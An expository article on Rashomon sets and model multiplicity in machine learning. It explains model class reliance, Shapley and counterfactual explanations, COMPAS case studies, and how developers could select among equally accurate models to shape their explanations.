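# Rashomon sets and model multiplicity: how a developer can choose a model for its explanation

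## What are equally good models, and what do explanations say about them?

In machine learning, model multiplicity is the existence of many models that predict the same thing almost equally well but differ in some other respect, such as the information they use. Suppose a lender has two models that predict whether an applicant will default on a loan, and each gets 80% of past cases right. The income model relies mostly on income, and the postcode model relies mostly on postcode. Both can do equally well because people on low incomes tend to live in the same areas. Suppose both models reject the same applicant, who asks the lender why. The true answer is "mainly your income" if the lender uses the income model and "mainly your postcode" if it uses the postcode model. The lender therefore determines which answer is true when it chooses a model, and it can choose either one without losing accuracy.

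A model here is a function that takes facts about a case, called features, and returns a prediction. A loss function measures how far the prediction is from the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, the simplest loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. Developers usually measure the average loss on held-out data, which are cases kept out of training, because a model can predict very well on cases it has in effect memorised. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that many real datasets have many equally good models, so the lender's situation is not unusual.

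### The Rashomon set and its tolerance

"Almost equally well" needs a definition. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, start with a model class $\mathcal{F}$ (all the candidates under consideration, for instance all linear models) and a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the reference model's:

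$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}L(f,Z) \le \mathbb{E}L(f_{\text{ref}},Z) + \epsilon \}$$

Here $Z$ is a case drawn at random, with its features and its outcome, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance: how much worse than the reference a model may score and still count as equally good. The reference is usually the best model anyone has found, but it need not be. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a flowchart that a hospital already uses to predict how severe an injury is. (A mediocre reference makes for a bigger set, since more models can match it.)

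*Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) instead uses a proportional tolerance, so a model belongs to the set if its risk (expected loss) is at most $(1+\epsilon)$ times that of the best candidate. The additive and proportional forms can differ substantially when errors are rare. If the best model errs on 20% of cases, an additive tolerance of one percentage point and a proportional tolerance of 5% both allow error rates up to 21%. If the best model errs on 2% of cases, the additive tolerance allows up to 3%, which is 50% more errors than the best model makes, while the proportional tolerance allows only 2.1%.

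Neither formula fixes the tolerance $\epsilon$. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) treats it as dependent on the application. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) notes that developers can only estimate the lowest loss a model class could achieve, since they have finitely many cases, and suggests setting $\epsilon$ from a confidence interval around the lowest loss observed.

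Statistical tests only partly settle which models are equally good, because the result depends on the size of the test set and the choice of test. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of four neural networks on each of five kinds of medical image. Instead of an ad hoc margin such as 1%, they set the threshold at the error rate where a model's confidence interval stops overlapping with that of the best copy. For one network on breast ultrasound, with 156 test images, the best copy erred on 9.6% of images and the threshold was 21.8%. For the same network on blood cells, with 3,421 test images, the figures were 0.7% and 1.4%. The smaller test set explains only part of the wider margin on ultrasound, because the higher starting error also widens it. On abdominal scans, for another of the networks, the interval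 method separated only two of the 50 copies from the best one. McNemar's test, which compares two models case by case, left only about 12% of the other copies indistinguishable from the best on the test images. Both methods are defensible, but the first leaves the developer with dozens of equally good models and the second with a handful.

Whoever sets the tolerance controls how many models there are to choose from. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) advises companies looking for a less discriminatory model to pick the highest tolerance possible, since a larger set gives them more to search. A high tolerance would also help a developer looking for a model with any other property.

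### From Breiman's essay to underspecification

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to the same violent encounter agree on the facts but give very different accounts of what happened. The statistician Leo Breiman used "Rashomon effect" in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) for the situation where many different equations have about the same minimum error. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) recounts that Breiman credited the earlier observation to Peter McCullagh and John Nelder, who had told statisticians in 1989 to expect data that support several models almost equally.

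Breiman gives the example of looking for the best regression equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and generally many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three such equations for illustration. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other. Each equation, he wrote, "tells a different story about which variables are important". He found similar variety in neural networks when he trained a small one 100 times on simple data, with new random starting weights each time, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

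Breiman was worried about what a fitted model can teach anyone about nature. Two statisticians can each fit a model that passes the standard checks and reach different conclusions about the mechanism behind the data. When the lender's applicant asks "Why did you refuse me?", the question is about the lender's model, not about what causes people to default, and it has a correct answer once a model is in use. But as in Breiman's case, more than one model could fit the data well, so the data did not determine which correct answer the applicant would get.

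Two decades later, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), at Google and elsewhere, studied a closely related problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data, even with the training data and the type of model fixed. In the clearest case, the only difference is the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in this way. All had about 75.9% accuracy on the usual test, with a spread of roughly a tenth of a percentage point, but that accuracy was a poor guide to how they would do on images of a different kind.

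Their simplest example shows how this can happen. In a standard epidemic model, infections early in an outbreak grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference, so many pairs of $\beta$ and $D$ fit the counts equally well, and some of those pairs predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) later connected this work to Breiman's essay, describing the Rashomon effect as the existence of equally accurate models that process the information in the data in substantially different ways.

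### The choices that produce different models

The seed is the smallest of the choices involved. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, describe every decision in developing a model as a fork whose branches may lead to different models of similar accuracy. When cleaning its data, a lender has to decide which old loans to drop and what to do about missing incomes. It also has to select features and a model family, such as a linear formula, a collection of decision trees or a neural network. It then has to choose hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as how many cases the network processes at a time. Heilmann and Corbucci add the rule for when to stop training and the method of evaluation. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, tried 408 combinations of model family and hyperparameters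 on each of three credit and insurance datasets, with three seeds per combination. That gave 1,224 models per dataset, of which they treated the best 3%, or 36 models, as approximately equivalent.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) sorts development choices into those that vary the data and those that vary the model, and argues that a fair sample of the good models has to vary both. Feature selection alone can create large differences between good models. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each using different representatives from clusters of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The scores performed about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied far more on non-British ones.

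A random seed can control several sources of randomness in training. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout (the random switching-off of parts of a network during training) in each pool. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally left fewer models within a given tolerance of the best. But those models' explanations differed most in which features they ranked as most important, even when the models predicted the same class. The number of good models is therefore a poor measure of how many different explanations they give.

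Developers make some of these decisions more deliberately than others. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, distinguishes intentional choices, which a developer makes knowing their effect, from conventional choices, made out of habit, and arbitrary ones, such as the random seed. Most real choices mix these types. In an AIhub interview, *Studying multiplicity* (2026), Ganesh gives batch size and data cleaning as examples of decisions that steer a developer towards one interpretation of the data over another. Such decisions presumably attract little notice because somebody has to make them anyway.

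### Permutation importance, Shapley values and counterfactuals

What an applicant or a regulator hears about a model depends on the method of explanation, and there are three common kinds. Permutation importance describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The developer shuffles one column, so that each applicant gets some other applicant's income, and measures how much the loss rises. Fisher and colleagues divide the loss after shuffling by the loss before and call the ratio model reliance. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and 2 means that its loss doubles without it. (They call the range of this ratio across a Rashomon set model class reliance.)

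The other two methods explain a single decision. The table gives invented figures for the lender's two models to illustrate the methods. It shows each model's predicted chance of default for the refused applicant, and for versions of the applicant with a typical income, a typical postcode or both. The lender refuses anyone above 25%.

| Income | Postcode | Income model | Postcode model |
|---|---|---|---|
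| typical | typical | 10% | 10% |
| applicant's | typical | 34% | 12% |
| typical | applicant's | 14% | 36% |
| applicant's | applicant's | 40% | 40% |

A Shapley value is a feature attribution: it assigns each feature a share of the gap between this prediction and a baseline, here the 30 points between 40% and 10%. It does so by averaging the effect of adding the feature over every subset of the other features. In the form that Brunet and colleagues use, the Shapley value of feature $k$ for applicant $x$ under model $f$ is

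$$\phi_k(x;f) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{M}\setminus\{k\}} \binom{M-1}{|S|}^{-1} \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[ f(u(x,R,S\cup\{k\})) - f(u(x,R,S)) \big]$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all $M$ features, and $u(x,R,S)$ is a composite applicant with $x$'s own values for the features in $S$ and the values of a reference applicant $R$ for the rest. With two features and one typical applicant as the reference, the formula reduces to a plain average of two differences. For the income model:

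- income: ½(34 − 10) + ½(40 − 14) = 25 points
- postcode: ½(14 − 10) + ½(40 − 34) = 5 points

For the postcode model, the same arithmetic gives 3 points to income and 27 to postcode. Both pairs add up to 30, and both are correct. SHAP, the software commonly used for this, would report income as the main reason under one model and postcode under the other. In a linear model with features measured from their averages, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the applicant's value. Two models that weight a feature differently therefore give it different attributions for every applicant who is not exactly average on that feature.

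A counterfactual explanation instead gives a change, ideally a small one, that would have reversed the decision. Under the income model, a typical income would lower the applicant's prediction to 14% and get them the loan, while moving to a typical postcode would leave it at 34%. Under the postcode model, only the move would get them the loan. An applicant who spends two years raising their income on the lender's advice has wasted the effort if the lender has since switched to the postcode model. Ganesh and colleagues cite several studies in which counterfactuals from one good model often failed on another.

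The table also shows why equal accuracy does little to prevent this. If income and postcode are strongly correlated, few real applicants fall in the two middle rows, so accuracy on held-out data depends almost entirely on the top and bottom rows, where the models agree. The Shapley values and counterfactuals depend on the middle rows, where the data barely constrain either model.

The lender's two models give this applicant the same decision but different explanations. Equally good models can also give the same person different predictions, which is called predictive multiplicity. Explanatory multiplicity means that equally good models give different explanations, even when their predictions agree. These explanations can differ in direction as well as emphasis. Brunet and colleagues describe an applicant who is told that existing lines of credit counted heavily against them, when under a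 trivially different model the same lines of credit would have counted in their favour.

### Choosing a model for its explanation

The lender found its two models by chance, but it could also search for one deliberately. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a family of methods that search a Rashomon set for models with a desired property. A prominent use is finding models that discriminate less, and a developer could search for a desired explanation in the same way. A lender that would rather not discuss postcodes, which can act as a proxy for race, could train a few hundred models, discard every one in which postcode ranks high, and deploy the most accurate of the rest. Black and colleagues welcome the freedom that multiplicity gives developers to pursue fairness and other values without losing accuracy, but warn that the same freedom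 could mask intentional discrimination.

This lender's explanation describes the deployed model accurately, and anyone who recomputes the Shapley values will get the same numbers. But the lender chose that model for its explanation, and no one can tell this from the numbers. This is an example of selection, which means choosing among ordinarily trained models based on their explanations or outputs. It differs from editing, where a developer alters a trained model, or trains it with a special penalty, to change its explanation or output. Selection aimed at a wanted explanation is called X-hacking, after p-hacking, the practice of trying statistical analyses until one comes out significant.

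## How much can reliance on a feature vary among equally good models?

A lender that would rather not discuss postcodes needs a good model that relies little on them, and a way to measure that reliance. Fisher and colleagues define model reliance, which measures how much a single model relies on a feature, and model class reliance, which is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance across the Rashomon set. When that range is wide, the developer has a lot of choice about what to report for that feature.

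### Measuring one model, then all the good ones

Start with the model's original loss, its average loss on cases as they are. Next, take two applicants, $a$ and $b$. Keep $b$'s outcome and $b$'s other features, but replace $b$'s postcode with $a$'s, and record the model's loss on this composite. The average over all such pairs is the switched loss. Model reliance is the switched loss divided by the original:

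$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,L\{f, (Y^{(b)}, X_1^{(a)}, X_2^{(b)})\}}{\mathbb{E}\,L\{f, (Y, X_1, X_2)\}}$$

Here $X_1$ is the feature of interest (or a group of features, switched together) and $X_2$ is everything else. Switching keeps the mix of postcodes the same but breaks the link between an applicant's postcode and everything else about them. An ordinary shuffle tries one random pairing of applicants with postcodes, but Fisher and colleagues use all $n(n-1)$ pairings of two different cases, so their result doesn't depend on a random shuffle.

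Reliance can fall below 1 if a model predicts better when the feature is replaced with noise. This can happen when the model raises its prediction for higher values of a feature that should lower it. Fisher and colleagues show that in many such cases the class also contains a model that predicts at least as well and has a reliance of exactly 1, so they cut off their reported ranges at 1.

In symbols, the two ends of model class reliance are

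$$MCR_-(\epsilon) = \min\{MR(f) : f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)\}, \qquad MCR_+(\epsilon) = \max\{MR(f) : f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)\}.$$

If the minimum is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the feature, so the developer can't avoid reporting that reliance by choosing a different good model. If the maximum is close to 1, no good model relies much on the feature. If the minimum is 1, at least one good model doesn't rely on it, so the developer can deploy that model and truthfully report no reliance. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) interprets the minimum and maximum the same way, and computes them for small decision trees by listing every good tree. The range doesn't depend on the training algorithm, because it covers every model in the class that is within the tolerance.

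All three situations can occur in one dataset. In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2019) fitted logistic models to survey data on whether drivers would accept a coupon for a coffee shop. Reliance on whether the person ever drinks coffee ranged from 1.19 to 1.31 among the good models, so every good model relied on it. Reliance on sunny weather was 1.00 in all of them. Reliance on whether the driver had somewhere urgent to be ranged from 1.06 to 1.16. Dong and Rudin then imagined an analyst who distrusted the urgency answers because the survey didn't put anyone in an urgent situation. For this case, they picked the good model that relied on those answers least. Its reliance on them was 1.06, compared with 1.10 for the most accurate model, but its loss was about 3% higher and it relied slightly more on several other features.

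The analyst in that example has a respectable reason, but Smith, Mansilla and Goulding (2020), in *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests*, point out that someone could use the same technique to pick a model that serves their own aims at other people's expense, and still claim that it performs optimally. They add that this may go unnoticed if the model is proprietary.

### A worked example with two features

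A small linear example shows where the range comes from. Let $x_1$ be a score for an applicant's postcode, $x_2$ the applicant's income, and $y$ a measure of how well the applicant repays. Both features are standardised (mean 0, variance 1) and their correlation $\rho$ is 0.95. The truth is

$$y = 0.3x_1 + 0.3x_2 + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance 1. The loss is squared error, so the best possible model has a loss of exactly 1. Suppose the lender accepts any linear model whose loss is within 1% of that. Here are three that qualify:

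| Model | Weight on postcode | Weight on income | Loss | Reliance on postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| balanced | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.000 | 1.18 |
| income-only | 0 | 0.585 | 1.009 | 1.00 |
| postcode-heavy | 0.6 | 0.015 | 1.009 | 1.68 |

To check the losses, write $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the amounts by which a model's weights miss the true ones. The loss is then

$$1 + d_1^2 + d_2^2 + 2\rho\, d_1 d_2.$$

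The last term is negative when the two misses have opposite signs. Too much weight on postcode does little harm if the model puts too little on income, because the two features have almost the same value for nearly every applicant. For the postcode-heavy model, $d_1 = 0.3$ and $d_2 = -0.285$, so the terms add up to $0.0900 + 0.0812 - 0.1625$, or about 0.009.

For the reliances, Fisher and colleagues derive a formula that covers any linear model with squared error. With two features and weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, it is

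$$MR = 1 + \frac{2\beta_1\,[\mathrm{Cov}(y,x_1) - \beta_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2)]}{e_{\text{orig}}}.$$

The covariance of $y$ with $x_1$ is $0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.95 = 0.585$. The balanced model has a reliance of $1 + 2 \times 0.3 \times (0.585 - 0.285) = 1.18$, and the postcode-heavy model has a reliance of $1 + 2 \times 0.6 \times (0.585 - 0.014) / 1.009 = 1.68$. The income-only model has $\beta_1 = 0$, so switching postcodes can't change its predictions.

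How much does it cost to drop postcode altogether? Setting its weight to zero makes $d_1 = -0.3$, and the loss becomes $1 + 0.09 + d_2^2 - 0.6\rho\, d_2$. The best response is to raise the weight on income by $d_2 = 0.3\rho$. That leaves a loss of

$$1 + 0.09(1-\rho^2).$$

At a correlation of 0.95 the extra loss is 0.0088, just inside the 1% tolerance, and at 0.9 it is 0.0171, which is outside. The extra loss reaches the tolerance at a correlation of about 0.943. The next table gives the extra loss at several correlations, along with the full range of reliance on postcode across every linear model within the tolerance.

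| Correlation | Extra loss without postcode | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| 0.9 | 1.7% | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.2% | 1.00 | 2.99 |

The tolerance, noise and true weights are the same in every row. Only the redundancy, the degree to which income carries the same information as postcode, changes, so it accounts for all of the widening. The balanced model has a reliance of 1.18 in every row, so a lender that reported only this figure would be accurate but wouldn't show how many others it could have reported. At a correlation of 0.9, the lender can't drop postcode, but it can still get the reliance down to 1.01, which many readers would take for no reliance.

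A correlation of 0.95 between any two real features is unusual. With more features, though, postcode can be redundant if all the others together predict it well. Dropping it from a linear model increases the loss by its squared weight times $(1 - R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of its variance that the other features explain. Twenty features that each correlate modestly with postcode might jointly explain most of that variance. The increase is also small for any feature with a small enough weight, even if nothing else resembles it. But a developer gains little from hiding a feature that hardly matters, so redundancy is the greater concern.

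Ordinary training can produce models this different. If the lender fits the weights by least squares to 100 past loans, the standard error of the weight on postcode is $1/\sqrt{100(1-\rho^2)}$, or about 0.32. Weights of 0 and 0.6 are both within one standard error of the true weight, so a lender that refitted the same formula to a few batches of loans could easily get both.

A model can use a feature even when its measured reliance on that feature is 1.00, which means no reliance. At a correlation of 0.99, for example, a model with weights of 0.09 on postcode and 0.603 on income is within the tolerance and has a reliance on postcode of 1.00, yet moving an applicant to another postcode changes its prediction. This happens because model reliance is based on average loss, and here two effects on the loss cancel out. This can also help a developer hide a model's use of a feature.

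### Redundancy in larger models

Smith and colleagues built a cleaner test of the same mechanism for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Two yes-or-no variables, A and B, together predict the outcome perfectly, but neither is any use alone. A third variable, C, is an exact copy of B. Scrambling A lowers any perfect model's accuracy by 50 percentage points, so A's range is 50 to 50. The range for B and for C is 0 to 50, since a model can use either. Their method recovered these values almost exactly. To find the low end for a variable, it replaces that variable in the trees wherever another would split the cases in the same way, which only works if the data contain such a substitute.

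On a standard dataset of breast tumours, where the measurements overlap heavily, Smith and colleagues found wide ranges of reliance for almost every measurement. For each one, some equally accurate forest didn't rely on it. Each range assumes that the model can still use the other measurements, so these results don't show that a forest could drop them all at once. In the lender's example, dropping either feature raises the loss by less than 1%, but dropping both raises it by 35%.

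*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) has a more recent example, with 1,000 synthetic features and logistic models that each use only a few of them. The features that the best 1,000 models relied on heavily were mostly the ones that generated the outcome. The main exception was feature 599, which appeared in place of the closely correlated feature 600 and had a similar importance score. The swap hardly affects prediction, but it would matter a lot if the developer had to justify using feature 600.

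### Race, sex and the COMPAS score

Fisher and colleagues applied their measure to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had published records from Broward County, Florida, including defendants' COMPAS scores. It had also modelled those scores with race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race or proxies for it. Dong and Rudin argue that this inference is unsound because another model might fit the scores equally well without race.

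Fisher and colleagues used data on 3,373 defendants to build models that predicted the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not whether the defendants reoffended. The models could use two groups of features, which the researchers labelled inadmissible (race and sex) and admissible (age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony). The model class was flexible enough to fit curves and interactions. They used 500 defendants to set up the class and train a reference model, set the tolerance at 10% of the loss, and used the other 2,873 to measure reliance.

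| Feature group | Reference model | Range over good models | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, priors and charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

(The bootstrap interval accounts for chance in who was sampled by redrawing the data many times and recomputing the range.) Someone modeling these scores from the five features could therefore have reported either no reliance or fairly substantial reliance on race and sex, while raising the loss by at most 10%. They could not have reported low reliance on age, priors and charge as a group, because every good model depended on that group.

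The range depends on the tolerance, and 10% is generous. Smith and colleagues repeated the analysis with random forests and got broadly similar results. Race was again unnecessary, and other variables could partly replace age. When the researchers reduced the tolerance to zero, the range for age shrank sharply, while the ranges for some other variables changed much less.

Dong and Rudin used records of 7,214 defendants from the same county to predict actual reoffending within two years. Among both logistic models and small decision trees, they found good models that did not rely on race. Race tended to matter only in models where the prior record mattered less. For the logistic models, reliance on race went up to about 1.05 and reliance on prior record up to about 1.13, but no good model reached both maximums. So a developer who wants race to look unimportant can choose a good model that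 relies more on prior record.

Fisher and colleagues had no access to COMPAS and couldn't switch its inputs, so they need an assumption to apply these ranges to it. They assume that at least one good model in their class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies for them that are missing from the dataset. COMPAS itself needn't be in the class. If the assumption holds, COMPAS's reliance is within the range, and they conclude that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest one.

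This is weaker than assuming that COMPAS has a particular mathematical form, but it is still a strong assumption. It is hard to take literally, because COMPAS reproduces its own scores without error, so its original loss is zero and the ratio that defines its reliance is undefined. The assumption makes more sense as a claim about the average COMPAS score among defendants who share the same five recorded features, which matches how Fisher and colleagues set up their simulations. But then the result describes how average scores vary with race and sex among people of similar age, record and charge, which is worth knowing but doesn't measure how COMPAS works internally.

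These figures also depend on how the variables are grouped. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that prior convictions can act as a proxy for race, because arrest rates for minor and drug-related offences differ between racial groups. The admissible group's range of 1.77 to 3.61 therefore includes any influence of race that runs through the prior record, and the figure for race and sex excludes it. Importance is also harder to measure when relevant variables are missing from the data, a problem that *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) addresses for sets of good models.

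Fisher and colleagues also tested what happens when the model class can't capture the true relationship. They simulated outcomes that depended on two features through a curve, fitted only straight-line models, and checked how often the resulting interval contained the true reliance. The intervals still worked under moderate curvature, where a standard bootstrap of single models had started to fail. With stronger curvature both methods failed, mostly because no good straight-line model had the right reliance. More data generally made the failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

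Recent evidence suggests that the choice of class matters in practice. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared feature attributions from accurate models trained on the same split of the data. Trees agreed perfectly with each other, as did linear models, but the attributions of trees and linear models often conflicted. Neural networks agreed only moderately with each other. These attributions explain single predictions and don't measure model reliance, but they suggest that a range computed for one class may not cover models in other classes. The random-forest replication gives some reassurance about the Broward result on race, because it used a quite different class and produced a similar result.

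Overall, the analysis is good evidence about the models that someone could build from those five features, and much weaker evidence about COMPAS.

### Conditional reliance

In the lender's example, the postcode-heavy model has a reliance of 1.68 on postcode, which adds almost nothing to what income already provides. Fisher and colleagues also define conditional model reliance, which measures how much a model relies on information that only the feature provides. To compute it, they switch postcodes only between applicants who match on every other feature, so an applicant gets the postcode of someone with the same income. They then divide the resulting loss by the original loss, as before.

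Income explains about 90% of the variance in postcode here, so people with the same income have similar postcodes and the switch changes little. If the features are normally distributed, conditional reliance on postcode is 1.02 for the balanced model, 1.00 for the income-only model and 1.03 for the postcode-heavy model. Ordinary reliance was 1.18, 1.00 and 1.68 for the same models. The range narrows because good models differ mainly in which feature they use for the information that income and postcode share, and the conditional measure leaves that information out.

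However, a narrow range close to 1 is easy to misread. The balanced model's conditional reliance on income is also 1.02, so each feature looks dispensable even though the two together contain all the information that predicts repayment. A lender could also make postcode look unimportant, without changing the model, by reporting conditional reliance. The postcode-heavy model scores 1.03 for postcode on that measure but 1.68 on the other.

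Switching the two features together, as one group, gives a more stable answer. Reliance on the pair is 1.70 for the balanced model, 1.68 for the income-only model and 1.71 for the postcode-heavy model. The lender has hardly any choice about how much its model relies on the pair, and a great deal about how to divide the credit within it. (Someone still has to decide which features belong in the group, and the Broward analysis shows how much can depend on that.)

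Unrestricted switching also creates people who couldn't exist, which is another reason to restrict it. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The training data contain no such cases, so a model's predictions for them are close to arbitrary. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) had already argued that permutation measures mislead when flexible models are trained on correlated features.

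Scrambling a variable freely can greatly distort its measured importance. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to Boston house prices. Freely scrambling one variable raised the squared error by about 220, roughly thirty times the model's ordinary error, and made that variable look like the most important. When they restricted the scrambling to plausible values, the error rose by only about 0.7. A random forest on the same data showed little distortion.

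This especially affects the top of a model class reliance range. The maximum comes from the good model whose loss rises most after switching, and that could easily be a model that behaves strangely on impossible cases, since the data can't rule it out. I would therefore trust a low minimum more than a high maximum.

Conditional reliance is harder to estimate because cases rarely match exactly when there are many features, or continuous ones. Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting the feature from the others and switching only the prediction errors between cases. Borgonovo and colleagues found that this still produces some cases outside the range of the real data. They propose converting each feature to its rank on a bell curve before switching the errors, then converting back, which keeps every new value within the feature's actual range.

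### What a finite sample can guarantee

The definition of model class reliance refers to the whole population, but an analyst only has a sample. In a sample, some good models look bad and some bad ones look good, and the reliance of each is itself only an estimate. Fisher and colleagues prove bounds that allow for both problems. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true maximum satisfies

$$MCR_+(\epsilon) \le \widehat{MCR}_+(\epsilon_{\text{out}}) + Q_{\text{out}}, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{out}} = \epsilon + 2B_{\text{ref}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2n}}$$

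The hat marks a value computed from the sample, $n$ is the number of cases, and $B_{\text{ref}}$ is the most by which a model's loss on one case can differ from the reference model's. The analyst widens the tolerance slightly so that the set almost certainly includes the true extreme model. The analyst then finds the highest reliance in this larger set and adds a margin $Q_{\text{out}}$ for error in measuring reliance. Both corrections shrink towards zero as $n$ grows. A matching bound applies to the minimum.

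These outer bounds limit how far the true range can extend beyond the estimated one, but the estimated range could still be too wide. A model might show extreme reliance in the sample only because it has overfitted, and it would not be a good model on new cases. To exclude this, Fisher and colleagues also prove inner bounds, which require a limit on how complex the model class is. If the inner and outer bounds are close together, the estimate is about right.

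Fisher and colleagues call the intervals that follow from their theorems "impractically large", and the Broward data show why. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, so if predictions stay in the same range, the squared error on one defendant can be as high as 81. With $B_{\text{ref}} = 81$, 2,873 defendants and $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem widens the tolerance by about 4.3. The reference model's loss was about 2.9 when Smith and colleagues replicated the analysis, so the widened set would admit models with more than twice that loss. The theorems do show that the estimates become reliable with enough data, but Fisher and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate the actual uncertainty. In their simulations, at least 95.9% of the bootstrap intervals contained the true range. However, *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing importance measures computed over a Rashomon set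 are not stable.

The theorems and the bootstrap account only for sampling variation. Both require that the model class, the tolerance and the reference model be fixed in advance, and that future cases come from the same population as the data. If a developer tries linear models, forests and neural networks and keeps whichever gives the most convenient reliance, the range for any one class doesn't cover all the models the developer chose from.

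## Can the set of good models be listed, and what decides its size?

Reporting a range of reliance requires searching the set of good models, and the range is only as reliable as that search. The search is easy for linear models with squared error, because the weights of the good models fill an ellipsoid and algebra gives the extremes. Few other model classes are this easy to search. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* describes listing the whole set as generally intractable. Researchers have listed the whole set for small decision trees, but they approximate or sample it for other classes.

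### Variable importance clouds

Model class reliance covers one feature at a time, so it doesn't show what a model with low reliance on postcode uses instead. Dong and Rudin keep that information. They record each good model's reliance on all $p$ features together, and call the collection of these records a variable importance cloud:

$$VIC(\mathcal{R}) = \{(mr_1(f), \dots, mr_p(f)) : f \in \mathcal{R}\}$$

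Each good model is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, measuring how much the model relies on that feature. Dong and Rudin plot this cloud of points two features at a time. The points on the outer edge are models whose loss is as high as the tolerance allows. If that edge slopes downwards, a developer choosing a model there can reduce reliance on one feature only by increasing reliance on the other.

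Their plots of the logistic models for Broward County show the trade-off between race and prior record as an edge of this kind. Where reliance on race was close to its maximum, reliance on prior record was only about 1.03 to 1.08, well below its maximum. The edge between age and prior record was vertical, so a developer could reduce reliance on prior record without relying more on age.

To draw the cloud for logistic regression, Dong and Rudin first need to find the good models. They sample 500 sets of weights at random around the best model, discard those whose loss is too high, and fit an ellipsoid to the rest. They then sample again from a slightly larger ellipsoid and repeat until the shape settles. This works because the good logistic models form a single convex region, so any blend of two good sets of weights is also good. Decision trees have no such region because a split on income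 can't be blended with a split on postcode.

### Listing every good decision tree

A decision tree makes a prediction by following a series of yes-or-no questions to the end of a branch, called a leaf. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) put the number of trees with only 20 features and at most four questions in a row at about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$, too many to check one by one. In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong and colleagues list all the good ones using TreeFARMS, an algorithm that rules out large groups of trees at once.

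TreeFARMS scores a tree by its error rate plus a small penalty for each leaf, and keeps every tree whose score is within a set percentage of the best. It builds trees from the top down, so a partial tree can have some leaves that are final and others that may still split. For each partial tree, it calculates the lowest score that any completion could achieve. If that score is over the threshold, it discards the partial tree and all its completions.

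Suppose the lender has 1,000 past loans and sets the penalty at 0.01 per leaf. The best tree makes 150 errors with five leaves, so its score is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, and a 10% tolerance puts the threshold at 0.22. Suppose a partial tree has three leaves, two of which are final and make 170 errors in total. If the third leaf added no errors, the score would be 0.17 + 0.03 = 0.20, and TreeFARMS would keep the partial tree. Suppose instead that the third leaf contains 25 pairs of applicants with identical records, where one repaid and the other defaulted. No tree can classify both members of a pair correctly, so there will be at least 25 more errors and the score can't be below 0.225. TreeFARMS drops this partial tree and every tree that could be grown from it.

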